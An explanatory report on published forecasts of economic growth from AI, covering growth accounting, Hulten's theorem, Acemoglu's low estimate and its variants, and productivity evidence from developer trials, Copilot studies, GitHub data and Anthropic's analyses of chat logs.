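# Economic growth forecasts from advanced AI and the productivity estimates behind them

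## What an AI growth forecast measures

An AI growth forecast estimates how much more a country, or the world, will produce because people and firms use artificial intelligence. Most such forecasts cover about ten years. Economists, banks, international organisations and AI researchers have published them since 2023, soon after chatbots and other generative AI (software that produces text, code or images on request) came into wide use. The results range from under 0.1 to about 30 percentage points of growth a year. They differ partly because forecasters disagree about what AI will be able to do and how fast firms will adopt it. They also differ because the forecasts measure different quantities, for different places and periods, although readers compare them as if they measured the same thing.

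### Output, productivity and their units

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of everything a country produces in a year. Real GDP leaves out the effect of price changes. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), a release from the bureau that compiles the US national accounts, puts growth in the third quarter of 2026 at an annual rate of 6.2% in current dollars and 4.3% in real terms. From here on, growth means real growth. Differences between growth rates are in percentage points, so a rise from 2% to 3% is one point.

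Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Its link to GDP is simple addition, to a close approximation:

growth of GDP = growth of labour productivity + growth of hours worked

If AI makes each hour of work 1% more productive while people work 1% fewer hours in total, GDP stays about the same. Turning a productivity forecast into a GDP forecast therefore requires an assumption about employment. Definitions of productivity also vary a little. In *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026), the US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) uses output per member of the labour force, so a shorter working week would lower its measure even if nobody became less productive per hour.

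Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output that the quantity of labour and capital does not explain, capital being machines, buildings and software. A firm that gets more out of the same staff and the same equipment has raised its TFP. The standard accounting formula is:

growth of labour productivity = growth of TFP + α × growth of capital per hour worked

Here α is the share of national income that goes to owners of capital, roughly a third in rich economies. When a new technology raises TFP, investment becomes more profitable, firms buy more equipment, and labour productivity rises by more than TFP did. Once capital has grown in step with output, the gain in labour productivity is 1/(1 − α) times the gain in TFP, or 1.5 times when α is a third. Economists at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, forecast that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 points a year to TFP growth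 in the United States, which they also express as 0.4 to 0.9 points of labour productivity growth. Comparing the TFP range with another forecast's labour productivity figure therefore understates the OECD's estimate by a third or more.

Growth figures are also hard to compare when they cover different places and periods, even within one report. In 2023, Goldman Sachs estimated a total rise of 7% in world GDP over ten years and, in the same report, a rise of 1.5 percentage points in annual US labour productivity growth.

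### One-time gains, lasting gains and doubling times

Suppose AI makes an economy 15% more productive, and firms take ten years to achieve the full gain. Spread evenly, the gain adds about 1.4 percentage points to growth each year, since 1.014 to the tenth power is about 1.15. An economy that would otherwise grow by 2% a year grows by about 3.4% for a decade. In the eleventh year, growth falls back to 2%. Output stays permanently 15% above the path it would have followed without AI, which economists call a level effect.

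A growth effect is a lasting rise in the growth rate. Over the first decade, one extra point a year raises output by less than a one-time 15% gain spread over the same ten years, which adds about 1.4 points a year. After about fourteen years, the extra point has raised output by more than the one-time gain, and after fifty years output is more than 60% above its old path.

The yearly figure for a level effect also depends on how long the change takes. The same 15% adds 2.8 points a year if firms need five years and 0.7 points if they need twenty, so two forecasts with the same final gain can have yearly figures that differ by a factor of four.

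Because growth compounds, a growth rate is easier to understand as the time an economy takes to double. That time is ln 2 / ln(1 + g), where g is the growth rate as a decimal, or roughly 70 divided by the rate in per cent when the rate is low.

| Growth a year | Years to double | Output after ten years (start = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 122 |
| 4.7% | 15 | 158 |
| 15% | 5 | 405 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 1,379 |

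The lowest published forecast, an extra 0.07 percentage points of growth a year, would shorten the time output takes to double from 35 years at 2% growth to just under 34. The fastest-growing East Asian economies of the twentieth century peaked at around 12% a year, a rate that doubles output in about six years. Explosive growth means growth far above historical rates, and researchers usually set the threshold at about 30% a year, roughly ten times the recent growth of the world economy. From here on, the term also covers rates down to about 10%. Some researchers use it only for growth that keeps accelerating, which is a much stronger claim than high but steady growth.

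### The US baseline

Forecasts of extra growth from AI need a baseline that assumes little or no AI, and for the United States that baseline is close to 2% a year. CBO's *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026) projects real GDP growth of 2.2% in 2026 and 1.8% a year from then to 2036. Federal Reserve officials' median projections in September were slightly higher, at 2.3% for 2026 and 2.4% for 2027 (Reuters, *Fed forecasts see latest hike followed by another before end of year*, 2026) and 2% for the longer run (Folha de Pernambuco, *Mediana das projeções do Fed para PCE e seu núcleo sobem*, 2026). A Chicago Fed working paper, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), puts typical forecasts from government agencies and private firms at 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run.

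All of these are below the historical average, which Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) puts at 3.1% a year since 1947. This is partly because the population is ageing, which slows the growth of the labour supply. Growth in a single quarter is a poor guide to the trend. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) gives an annualised rate of 0.2% at the end of 2025 and 4.3% three quarters later. CBO's economists give only a two-thirds chance that growth in 2026 will fall between 0.5% and 3.9%. With swings this large, an AI contribution of a few tenths of a percentage point would take years to detect in the GDP figures.

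The baseline also includes some effect from AI, since CBO (2026) lists faster productivity growth from wider use of generative AI among the forces behind its projection. Adding a forecast AI gain of 1.5 points to CBO's 1.8% therefore counts some of that effect twice. This hardly matters for the large forecasts, but even a modest allowance for AI in the baseline could be as large as the lowest ones.

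Growth forecasts can be converted into dollars using US GDP, which is about $32 trillion in 2026. The blog Conversable Economist uses that round figure, and CBO's numbers agree with it. CBO puts federal debt at $32.1 trillion, or 100.6% of GDP, which implies a GDP of $31.9 trillion. One extra percentage point of growth is thus worth about $320 billion in its first year. Conversable Economist calculates that in the OECD's most optimistic case for the United States, 1.3 extra points of growth a year, GDP would be $416 billion higher after one year and about $4.2 trillion higher after ten. The blog notes that this calculation leaves out compounding, and it also leaves out growth in the underlying economy. With both included and baseline growth of 2%, the difference after ten years is about $5.3 trillion in today's prices.

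Spending on AI also enters GDP directly, before anyone becomes more productive. A data centre counts as investment in the quarter when a company builds it. According to Econbrowser, AI investment contributed a lot to growth in the third quarter of 2026, but firms imported much of the equipment, which reduced the net contribution. The forecasts in this report mostly concern instead how much more the economy can produce once people use AI systems.

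### How far apart the forecasts are

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, by the economist Tom Cunningham (2025), compares fourteen forecasts of how many percentage points AI will add to annual growth. The lowest, from Daron Acemoglu of MIT, is 0.07 points. The figure is 1.5 for Goldman Sachs, 18 for the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, and 30 for Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI. Twelve of the fourteen forecasts are 2.8 points or lower, and the next highest is 18.

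The figures in the list measure different things. Acemoglu's is for TFP, Goldman's is for labour productivity and Epoch's is for world output. The 18% and 30% figures are total growth rates, although the column is for extra growth, so they are two or three points too high, which matters little at rates that large. It matters more whether a figure is a forecast of what will happen or a scenario that follows from certain assumptions. Epoch's model produces 30% growth by 2035 under its default settings, but its lead author, Ege Erdil, has written that he does not expect growth that high in the United States over the next ten years.

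The twelve lower figures are not independent judgements. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, took their assumption of 1.5 points from Goldman Sachs and from a Brookings Institution essay. Studies for the International Monetary Fund and the European Central Bank reuse Acemoglu's formula. The results cluster near the bottom partly because of a shared method, so the clustering should not count as a consensus. Cunningham also looked for any treatment of consumer surplus, the difference between what people would pay for something and what they do pay, and found none in thirteen of the fourteen forecasts.

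*The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (Shenk, 2026) converts a similar collection of forecasts into dollars. It applies each growth rate to US GDP, adding a 2% baseline to forecasts that gave only the extra growth, and finds that the gap between the highest and lowest paths nears a quadrillion dollars by 2035. An economy of $32 trillion in 2026 that grew by 30% a year would produce about $340 trillion in 2035, against $38 trillion at 2%, so the gap in that year is about $300 trillion. The total approaches a quadrillion only when the gaps for all ten years are added up. The calculation also applies to the United States a growth rate that Epoch's researchers computed for the world.

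### The usual chain of estimates

Most of the lower forecasts come from the same four steps. Forecasters treat the economy as a collection of tasks, which are units of work within a job, such as drafting a contract or checking an invoice. They then estimate the following.

1. Exposure, the share of tasks that AI could do or speed up, whether or not anyone uses it for them.
2. Adoption, the share of exposed tasks for which firms do use AI by the end of the period.
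3. The gain per task, as time or cost saved.
4. The effect on the whole economy, which requires a rule for adding up.

To measure exposure, researchers usually start from O*NET, a US government database that lists the tasks of each occupation, and rate how exposed each task is to AI. The European Central Bank study used GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, to analyse 16,937 tasks in 220 occupations. The result depends heavily on the definition of exposure. Acemoglu treats 20% of US tasks as exposed. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, counts a whole job as exposed if AI could automate at least half of its tasks, which gives 42% of jobs.

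The simplest rule for adding up gains across the economy is Hulten's theorem, named after the economist Charles Hulten. For small improvements in a well-functioning economy, the gain in total productivity is the sum of the gains in each activity, weighted by the activity's size relative to GDP. In an invented example, if 40% of the economy by value is exposed, firms adopt AI for half of that, and costs there fall by 20%, the economy-wide gain is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 4%, which is about 0.4 points a year over a decade. Doubling all three inputs raises the gain to 32%, or 2.8 points a year, and halving them lowers it to 0.5%, or 0.05 points a year. Changing three uncertain inputs by a factor of two is therefore enough to produce a range as wide as that of Cunningham's twelve lower figures, from 0.07 to 2.8.

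The total also depends on the method for adding up gains across industries. The OECD's economists let cheaper output in one industry lower costs in the industries that buy from it, which raises the estimated gain. They also let spending shift towards industries that AI barely improves, which reduces it. The size of this reduction depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input or task makes up for less of another. When it is below one, scarce tasks limit total output, so a task that AI does not improve can become a bottleneck.

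### What takes a forecast beyond the chain

This kind of multiplication has an upper limit, because AI cannot save more than the full cost of the tasks it affects, and people still have to do the rest. To forecast double-digit growth, modellers have to change one of two assumptions behind it.

The first assumption is that production needs people. With α at a third, an economy that doubles its machines but not its workforce gains only 26% in output, because each worker has more equipment than he or she can use well, so investment alone does not keep growth high. If machines could do every task, doubling them would double output, and part of that output could pay for more machines. The growth rate would then equal the share of output that people reinvest, times the yearly output from a dollar's worth of machines, minus the yearly rate of wear, regardless of the size of the workforce. Full automation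 does not guarantee fast growth. If a dollar of machinery yields 33 cents a year, people reinvest 20% of output and machines lose 5% of their value a year, all ordinary textbook values, the formula gives under 2%. If machinery yields 60 cents, people reinvest 40% and wear is 10%, it gives 14%. Korinek and Suh's 18% therefore depends on how productive and how cheap the machines become, as well as on how many tasks they can do.

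The second assumption is that AI does not affect the pace of new ideas. Shenk sets out the argument for dropping it. Any number of people can use an idea at once, so long-run growth comes from accumulating them, and the supply of human researchers has always limited how fast ideas accumulate. If AI systems can do research, the supply of researchers grows with computing power instead of population. In a mild version of the argument, AI raises the growth rate as well as giving a one-time gain. The Brookings essay, by Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Korinek, adds one percentage point a year for faster innovation to an 18% one-time gain. In the strong version, AI researchers help build more and better AI researchers, and growth accelerates. Shenk illustrates this with growth of 2% in the first year, 8% in the fifth and 25% in the tenth.

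The strong version holds only if the number of effective researchers rises faster than good ideas become harder to find. In May 2026 Shenk found little sign of this in the broad indicators. US patents per researcher showed no clear upturn, and drug approvals took as long as before. These measures lag research by years, so they cannot yet rule out the strong version.

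## Productivity gains measured in trials, firms and usage logs

Of the estimates usually combined to forecast economic growth from AI, researchers can measure the gain per task most directly, by comparing people who work with AI to people who work without it. Their results range from tasks that took 19% longer with AI to tasks that people finished about twelve times as fast.

Some of the difference comes from units. A person who works m times as fast saves 1 − 1/m of the time. Customer-support agents who resolve 14% more cases an hour therefore spend 12% less time on each case, and a threefold speed-up saves 67%. Forecasts that follow the usual chain need the share of time or cost saved.

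### Trials

Several growth forecasts use savings of 25 to 30% per task, a figure that goes back to 2023 studies of writing and customer support. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) summarises these studies. Noy and Zhang found that people who used ChatGPT for professional writing tasks finished faster by 0.8 standard deviations (a measure of the typical spread between people), and their texts were 0.4 standard deviations higher in quality. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that customer-support agents with an AI assistant resolved 14% more issues per hour.

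Early results for programmers were similar or larger. Peng and colleagues measured a 56% speed-up in a trial, but the task was to write a very basic web server. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) points out that little real software work looks like this and that the models had probably seen many similar programs in training. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports a time saving of about 21%, with a wide margin of error, in a trial of 96 Google engineers on a harder task. In laboratory studies like these, researchers usually pick one task that suits the software and tell people to use it. A forecaster who applies the result to all exposed tasks assumes that AI would help as much with the others.

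Dillon and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, tested AI on people's ordinary work. More than 6,000 employees of 56 large firms took part, and a randomly chosen group received Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook and Teams. The researchers used data the software records automatically. Employees with a licence spent 12 fewer minutes a week (7%) reading email, and those who used Copilot regularly saved about half an hour. Regular users also finished documents 12% faster.

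A later version of the analysis, *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), covers 7,137 workers at 66 firms and measures all time spent on email, which averaged 11.7 hours a week before the trial. Workers who used Copilot in more than half of the weeks spent 3.6 fewer hours a week on email, a 31% reduction. The average saving across everyone who received a licence, including those who rarely opened the program, was 1.3 hours, or about 3% of a 40-hour week.

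The share of weeks in which employees used Copilot ranged from 6% at one firm to 75% at another. An employee's firm predicted their use better than their industry or previous work habits did. Dillon and colleagues suggest that training and management may explain this, although they could not measure either.

The best-known negative result comes from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do. Becker and colleagues recruited 16 experienced developers who had worked on the large open-source projects in the study for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, which took two hours on average, and the researchers randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Anthropic's Claude models.

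In a trial by METR, software developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. They had expected AI to shorten the tasks by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had shortened them by 20%. Economists surveyed by METR predicted a saving of 39%, and machine-learning researchers predicted 38%. Becker and colleagues, who ran the trial, warn against generalising from the slowdown, because the developers knew their projects very well and the projects had strict quality standards. The error of about 40 percentage points in the developers' estimates is a wider problem for growth forecasts, because much of the evidence on AI's productivity effects consists of people's own estimates.

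In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports in its February update that, with AI, the ten developers who returned from the first trial finished tasks 18% faster and the 47 new developers finished them 4% faster. The margins of error run from 38% faster to 9% slower for the returning developers and from 15% faster to 9% slower for the new ones, so both ranges include no effect.

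METR considers these figures unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. The trial therefore missed the people and tasks with the most to gain, and METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than it measured. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably also put some people off. This kind of trial becomes harder to run as AI becomes more useful.

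### Company and platform records

Records of everyday work avoid this problem, but without random assignment researchers have to estimate what would have happened without AI. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output, measured in pull requests, within twelve months. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for colleagues to check before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at the company and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

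The company reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers submitted an average of 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, 2.09 times the early-2025 average of 21.2 a month. Developers' own use of AI explains only part of this rise. He and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied output by 1.46, after comparing each developer's output with their own earlier record and with co-workers' output in the same months. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and the rest of the gain came gradually with further use.

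The estimate also depends on the statistical method. Two methods that compare adopters only with developers who have not yet adopted give gains of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He et al. argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use. This is plausible, but the gap between estimates leaves the size of the effect very uncertain.

The company set no limits on AI spending and encouraged experiments, so He and colleagues treat their result as an upper bound for the industry. The gain was 44% in code projects begun since 2022, but the 12% gain in older projects was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7 times. The company's spending on Claude Code per pull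 request therefore rose more than tenfold, and a growth forecast has to subtract such costs from the savings.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from one year earlier, because developers who appear not to use AI today may be using it in private. They measured activity in commits, which are saved sets of changes to a program. Commits rose by 36% with tools that complete lines of code as people type. Agents that edit code alongside the developer added 109%, and agents that work on their own added 34%. These effects add up to the headline figure of about 180%, but no single group of developers achieved that gain, because the first effect was measured on people who adopted in 2022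 and the other two on people who adopted in 2025.

The 180% is also an average of individual percentages, which gives people who write little code as much weight as people who write a lot. If one developer goes from one commit a week to two, and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but total commits rise by only 11%. The weighting matters in the real data because agents that work alongside developers raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter and by 62% among the most active.

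*Who is using AI to code?* (2026) estimates a far smaller gain, using data on 160,000 GitHub developers. AI wrote about 29% of new Python functions (self-contained blocks of code) in the United States, but this raised code contributions by only 3.6%. The paper estimates AI's effect on total contributions, while Demirer and colleagues estimate the average effect on people who adopted particular tools. National growth forecasts depend on the effect on total output.

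### From chat logs to a national growth figure

Chat logs cover many occupations besides programming. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations*, published in late 2025, used them instead of a trial. It converted a language model's guesses about time into a national growth rate in five steps.

1. Claude read 100,000 real conversations and estimated how long each task would have taken a person alone and how long it took the person and Claude together. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Real-World Data Shows Claude Boosting Productivity, Anthropic Says*, the work would have taken people about 90 minutes, and Claude cut that by roughly 80%.
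2. Anthropic matched the conversations to occupational tasks and weighted each task by its share of working time in the occupation and by the occupation's share of all wages.
3. It added up the weighted gains with Hulten's theorem and assumed that the economy would achieve the total over ten years. The published figures imply a total of about 18%, or 1.8% a year.
4. AI saves labour but not capital, so Anthropic multiplied the result by labour's share of national income, about 64%. This gives 1.1 points a year of TFP growth, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says AI Could Nearly Double US Productivity Growth* explains.
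5. The extra investment that follows a rise in TFP brings the gain in labour productivity back to 1.8 points a year.

The first step is the least familiar because the model that did the work also estimates how much time it saved. Anthropic compared Claude's time estimates with recorded times for a set of software tasks and described the accuracy as promising. But the log leaves out the time users spend checking and correcting the answer after the conversation ends.

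The third step has a larger effect than it seems to, because Anthropic adds up the logarithms of the speed-ups instead of the time saved. Suppose a hypothetical worker spends a fifth of the week on a task that AI makes five times faster. If the worker keeps doing the same mix of tasks, the week's work now takes 0.8 + 0.2/5 = 0.84 of a week, and output per hour rises by 19%. The logarithmic rule gives 5 to the power of 0.2, a rise of 38%. It assumes that the worker still spends a fifth of the week on the task, produces five times as much of it, and that the extra output has some value. This may be right for a lawyer who could use more research, but it is wrong for someone who has to write one report a month.

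In January 2026 Anthropic revised the estimate in *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026), using one million conversations from the Claude website and one million records from businesses that build Claude into their own software. To allow for failed work, the report multiplied each task's gain by its success rate, again as judged by Claude. It also recalculated the figure with a lower elasticity of substitution, so that the tasks AI does not speed up hold back the rest of the job.

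| Assumptions | Added labour productivity growth, points a year |
|---|---|
| Original method | 1.8 |
| Counting failures | 1.2 (website), 1.0 (businesses) |
| Elasticity of 0.5 between tasks in a job | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| Elasticity of 0.5, counting failures | 0.8 (website), 0.6 (businesses) |
| Elasticity of 1.5 between tasks in a job | 2.2 to 2.6 |

An elasticity of 0.5 cuts the estimate roughly in half, as in the example of the invented worker who keeps the same mix of tasks. The adjustment for failures may still be too small. Multiplying by the success rate assumes that a failed attempt takes no time, but people lose time writing the request, reading a wrong answer and starting again.

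Appel and colleagues counted only tasks that appeared at least 200 times in the million conversations. This choice, described in one of the report's notes, changes the result more than any row of the table. Without the minimum, their method gives roughly 5 points a year, because many more tasks then count as ones that AI speeds up. They chose 200 because it reproduces the earlier 1.8, so the second report is not independent evidence for that figure. All of these numbers are for widespread use of AI models from late 2025, with no improvement in the models over the following decade.

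### Why gains shrink on the way to output

GitHub records each stage of software development, so researchers can trace how a gain at one stage becomes a smaller gain in finished products. Demirer and colleagues measured AI's effect at six stages, from lines of code to releases (finished versions that users can install).

| Stage | Increase with code completion only | Output with all three kinds of tool (1 = no AI) |
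|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 51% | 3.9 |
| Commits | 36% | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 11% | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 1.5 |
| Releases | 10% | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline to the human work that follows each stage, such as combining, checking and testing the code. Their results fit a very low elasticity of substitution, 0.25, between what AI produces and the human effort that comes after it. If writing code made up half the cost of software, then at this elasticity even free and unlimited code would raise the output of finished software by only about 26%. AI also tends to write longer code for the same purpose, which inflates line counts but does not explain the drop from pull requests to releases.

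Review is one of these human stages. At the company that He and colleagues studied, pull requests more than tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The company responded mostly by automating the checks. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. The share of pull requests with a written human comment therefore fell from 39% to 21%.

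Code quality did not visibly suffer. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes or fix AI-written code unusually often in the two weeks after it was added. He and colleagues note that these measures miss defects that appear later and code that becomes hard to maintain. If such problems are common, some of the time saved on writing code will be spent on repairs after the study period.

The choice of tasks has a similar effect. When AI makes some work faster, people do more of it, including tasks they would not have bothered with before. METR (2026) tried to measure this by surveying 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but estimated that the value of their work rose by a factor of only 1.4 to 2, depending on the question. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive data display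 that would have taken a long time by hand but matters little to the project. A forecaster who used the threefold speed-up would overstate the gain even if every respondent judged the time correctly.

Respondents may also overrate the value they get from AI. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier finding that developers misjudge their speed, gave the lowest figures of any group. METR also examined seven people who claimed gains of at least tenfold on two or more questions. It could inspect published work for only two, and concluded that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample probably leans towards those with strong views on AI.

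Much office work depends on other people's schedules. In Microsoft's trial, employees used Copilot mostly in Teams, to summarise meetings, yet the time they spent in meetings did not change. One person can answer email faster alone, but shortening a meeting requires everyone in it to agree, and the median participant had only one close colleague with access to the tool. Employees also did not produce significantly more documents in the later analysis. They gained about four hours a week of uninterrupted time, but the data do not show how they used it. If firms find no use for those hours, GDP does not rise, although the employees may be better off.

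Finished products add little if nobody uses them. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps has increased since mid-2025 in four large software marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, and that the increase was sharp in two of them. But total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of the four, and a growing share of new apps fails to attract even a modest audience. Either the additional apps are poor or people need time to find them, and the data don't show which. The data may also miss some useful output, because software that companies write for their own use does not appear in these marketplaces.

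Losses at each of these steps help explain how AI can write a large share of new code while its effect on national productivity still looks small in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by the Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026).

### Why the measured gains may be too low

A forecast for the next ten years needs an estimate of the gain from AI over the whole decade, but every study above measures tools that existed by April 2026. The savings of 25 to 30% come from 2023 chatbots. METR's developers went from 19% slower with AI to 18% faster in about a year, though the evidence for that change comes from the ten who took part in both trials. Appel and colleagues collected their data in November 2025, just before Anthropic released a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. In the business records, Claude succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a person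 three and a half hours, and they expect reliability on long tasks to improve.

Demirer and colleagues offer the most direct evidence that better models bring larger gains. They followed a fixed group of developers, those who adopted Claude Code in its first three weeks, so changes in membership could not affect the result. The effect on these developers' commits levelled off during the Opus 4 and 4.1 period, then rose sharply after the release of Opus 4.5. Demirer and colleagues attribute most of the growth in the gain to better models rather than to practice.

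He and colleagues could not confirm this. Their developers' output also rose over the same months, but it rose with each person's accumulated use of AI, and an invented release date in August 2025 showed as large an effect as the real ones. Gains from better models will continue for as long as the models improve, while gains from practice should level off once people have learned to use the tools. In either case, an average over people who have only recently started using AI understates the gain they will eventually make.

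Releases have grown more slowly than code: the gain in lines of code rose from 228% with the first coding tools to about 1,630% with the full set, while the gain in releases rose from 10% to 30%. Larger gains in releases depend on AI taking over reviewing, testing and releasing, or on firms reorganising those steps. In Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, a summary of the research for MIT's business school, Demirer says that some bottlenecks are technical and mechanical tasks that people do only because AI is not yet good at them, which suggests that better models could remove them. The spread of automated review at He and colleagues' company is an early sign of this, provided that code quality holds up.

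Better models can raise a saving of 25 to 30% by a factor of four at most, because savings cannot exceed the full cost of a task. They also increase the number of tasks AI can do, which may matter more. When Appel and colleagues counted every task in their sample, the same method gave about 5 percentage points of growth a year, up from 1.8, with no increase in the speed-up on each task.

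## Acemoglu's 0.66% and the forecasts that share its formula

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu 2025, first draft April 2024) makes the lowest of the well-known forecasts, that AI will raise total factor productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. Acemoglu multiplies the savings found in early trials of AI in writing and customer support by the share of the US economy where he expects firms to use AI. Other economists have since put their own numbers into his formula, with results as high as 1.24 percentage points a year, nearly twenty times his annual rate. Because the formula is a simple multiplication, anyone can trace the disagreement to particular inputs.

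### Hulten's theorem

The formula is a version of Hulten's theorem, which can be written as:

gain in TFP ≈ s₁ × c₁ + s₂ × c₂ + s₃ × c₃ + …

Each s is an activity's share of GDP, and each c is the proportion by which its cost falls. For a technology that affects many tasks, the sum reduces to one product:

gain in TFP ≈ share of GDP in the affected tasks × average cost saving in those tasks

Suppose that bookkeeping accounts for 2% of GDP and becomes 10% cheaper. The country can then produce everything it produced before with 0.2% less labour and capital. It can use what it saves to produce something else, so TFP rises by about 0.2%.

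When bookkeeping gets cheaper, firms may also buy more of it, some bookkeepers change jobs, and prices shift in industries that need a lot of accounts. Under the theorem, a forecaster can ignore these effects. In a competitive market, firms hire until an extra worker adds about as much value in one place as in another, so moving a few people from bookkeeping to sales changes total output very little.

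The shortcut requires markets that work well. If a company with little competition restricts its output to keep prices high, an extra worker adds more value there than elsewhere. Total output then depends on whether AI moves people towards that company or away from it. The changes also have to be small, because the formula uses each activity's share of GDP before AI arrives, and a large fall in cost changes that share. Acemoglu's forecast easily meets this condition, since he expects costs to fall by about 14% in less than 5% of the economy.

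### From 20% of tasks to 0.66%

Acemoglu bases exposure on ratings by Eloundou and colleagues (2023), who judged which tasks language models could greatly speed up. Those tasks account for 19.9% of GDP. He bases adoption on a study of computer vision (software that interprets images) by Svanberg and colleagues (2024), who estimated that US firms would save money by using it in only 23% of the tasks it could do.

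For the gain per task, he averages a 40% gain from the writing trial and a 14% gain from the customer-support study, which gives 27%. This saving applies only to labour, and tasks also need equipment, software and office space. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online calculator that lets readers change the inputs, puts labour's share of the cost of these tasks at 53.5% in Acemoglu's calculation. The rest is arithmetic:

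20% × 23% = 4.6% of the economy affected

27% × 53.5% = 14.4% saved on the affected tasks

4.6% × 14.4% = 0.66% more TFP after ten years

Spread over the decade, the gain is 0.07 percentage points a year. If the US economy starts at $32 trillion and grows by 2% a year, the full gain would be worth about $260 billion a year by the tenth year.

The April 2024 draft gave 0.71%. The difference matches a change in labour's share, since the same multiplication gives 0.71% with 57% in place of 53.5%. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), a blog post about the draft, notes that Acemoglu meant 0.71% in total over ten years, and says 0.71 percentage points a year would have been plausible.

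Acemoglu then lowers the estimate to 0.53% (0.55% in the draft) by assuming that AI saves less on tasks that are harder for it to learn. The tasks in the early trials were relatively easy to learn because they have a clear measure of success, such as whether a customer's problem went away. Many other exposed tasks depend heavily on context and have no such measure. For example, a company that chooses which of two products to develop never finds out how the rejected one would have sold. The estimate would fall by about this much if, for instance, hard tasks made up a quarter of the affected work and AI saved a quarter as much on them as on the others.

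METR's first trial somewhat supports this adjustment, since AI slowed experienced developers on large, familiar projects. If the returning developers' later speed-up is real, it suggests the adjustment should shrink as models improve.

The forecast for GDP is higher than the one for TFP because it includes the extra investment that follows. According to Business Today's *AI won't take your job anytime soon*, Acemoglu puts the gain at about 1.5% of GDP over ten years in a 2026 essay and calls his estimate "no more than a guesstimate". The usual multiplier of 1.5 would turn a TFP gain of 0.66% into only about 1% of GDP. Reaching 1.5% requires more investment than this multiplier implies, which is plausible for a technology that replaces some labour with software and computers.

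### The same formula with other inputs

In *AI and Growth* (2024), Aghion and Bunel keep Acemoglu's formula but change three of its four inputs. They give a range for each input and combine the ranges into lowest, main and highest estimates.

| Forecast | Exposed | Adopted | Labour saving | Labour's share of cost | Total gain | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 27% | 53.5% | 0.66% in ten years | 0.07 |
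| Aghion and Bunel, lowest | 18.5% | 23% | 27% | 57% | 0.65% in ten years | 0.07 |
| Aghion and Bunel, main | 60% | 50% | 40% | 57% | 6.8% in ten years | 0.68 |
| Aghion and Bunel, highest | 68% | 80% | 40% | 57% | 12.4% in ten years | 1.24 |
| Penn Wharton | 40% | – | – | – | 1.5% by 2035 | 0.2 at the peak, in 2032 |
| IMF staff, for Europe | – | – | – | – | about 1% in five years | 0.2 |

Aghion and Bunel's main estimate is 0.68 points a year, about ten times Acemoglu's 0.66% over a decade. They put France's underlying productivity growth at 0.5% a year, so an extra 0.68 points would more than double it.

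Aghion and Bunel's exposure figure of 60% comes from Pizzinelli and colleagues (2023), who looked at the abilities that jobs require. Two studies that rate individual tasks give 18.5% and 19.9%. The ability-based figure is higher because a job can require abilities that AI also has, such as reading comprehension, while consisting mostly of tasks that AI can't do. The 60% is also a share of tasks, while the formula needs a share of GDP. Aghion and Bunel assume that the two are similar as long as exposed tasks are not concentrated in a few industries. But exposure is highest in office work, which pays more than average, so this assumption may understate the share of GDP, even if 60% overstates the share of tasks.

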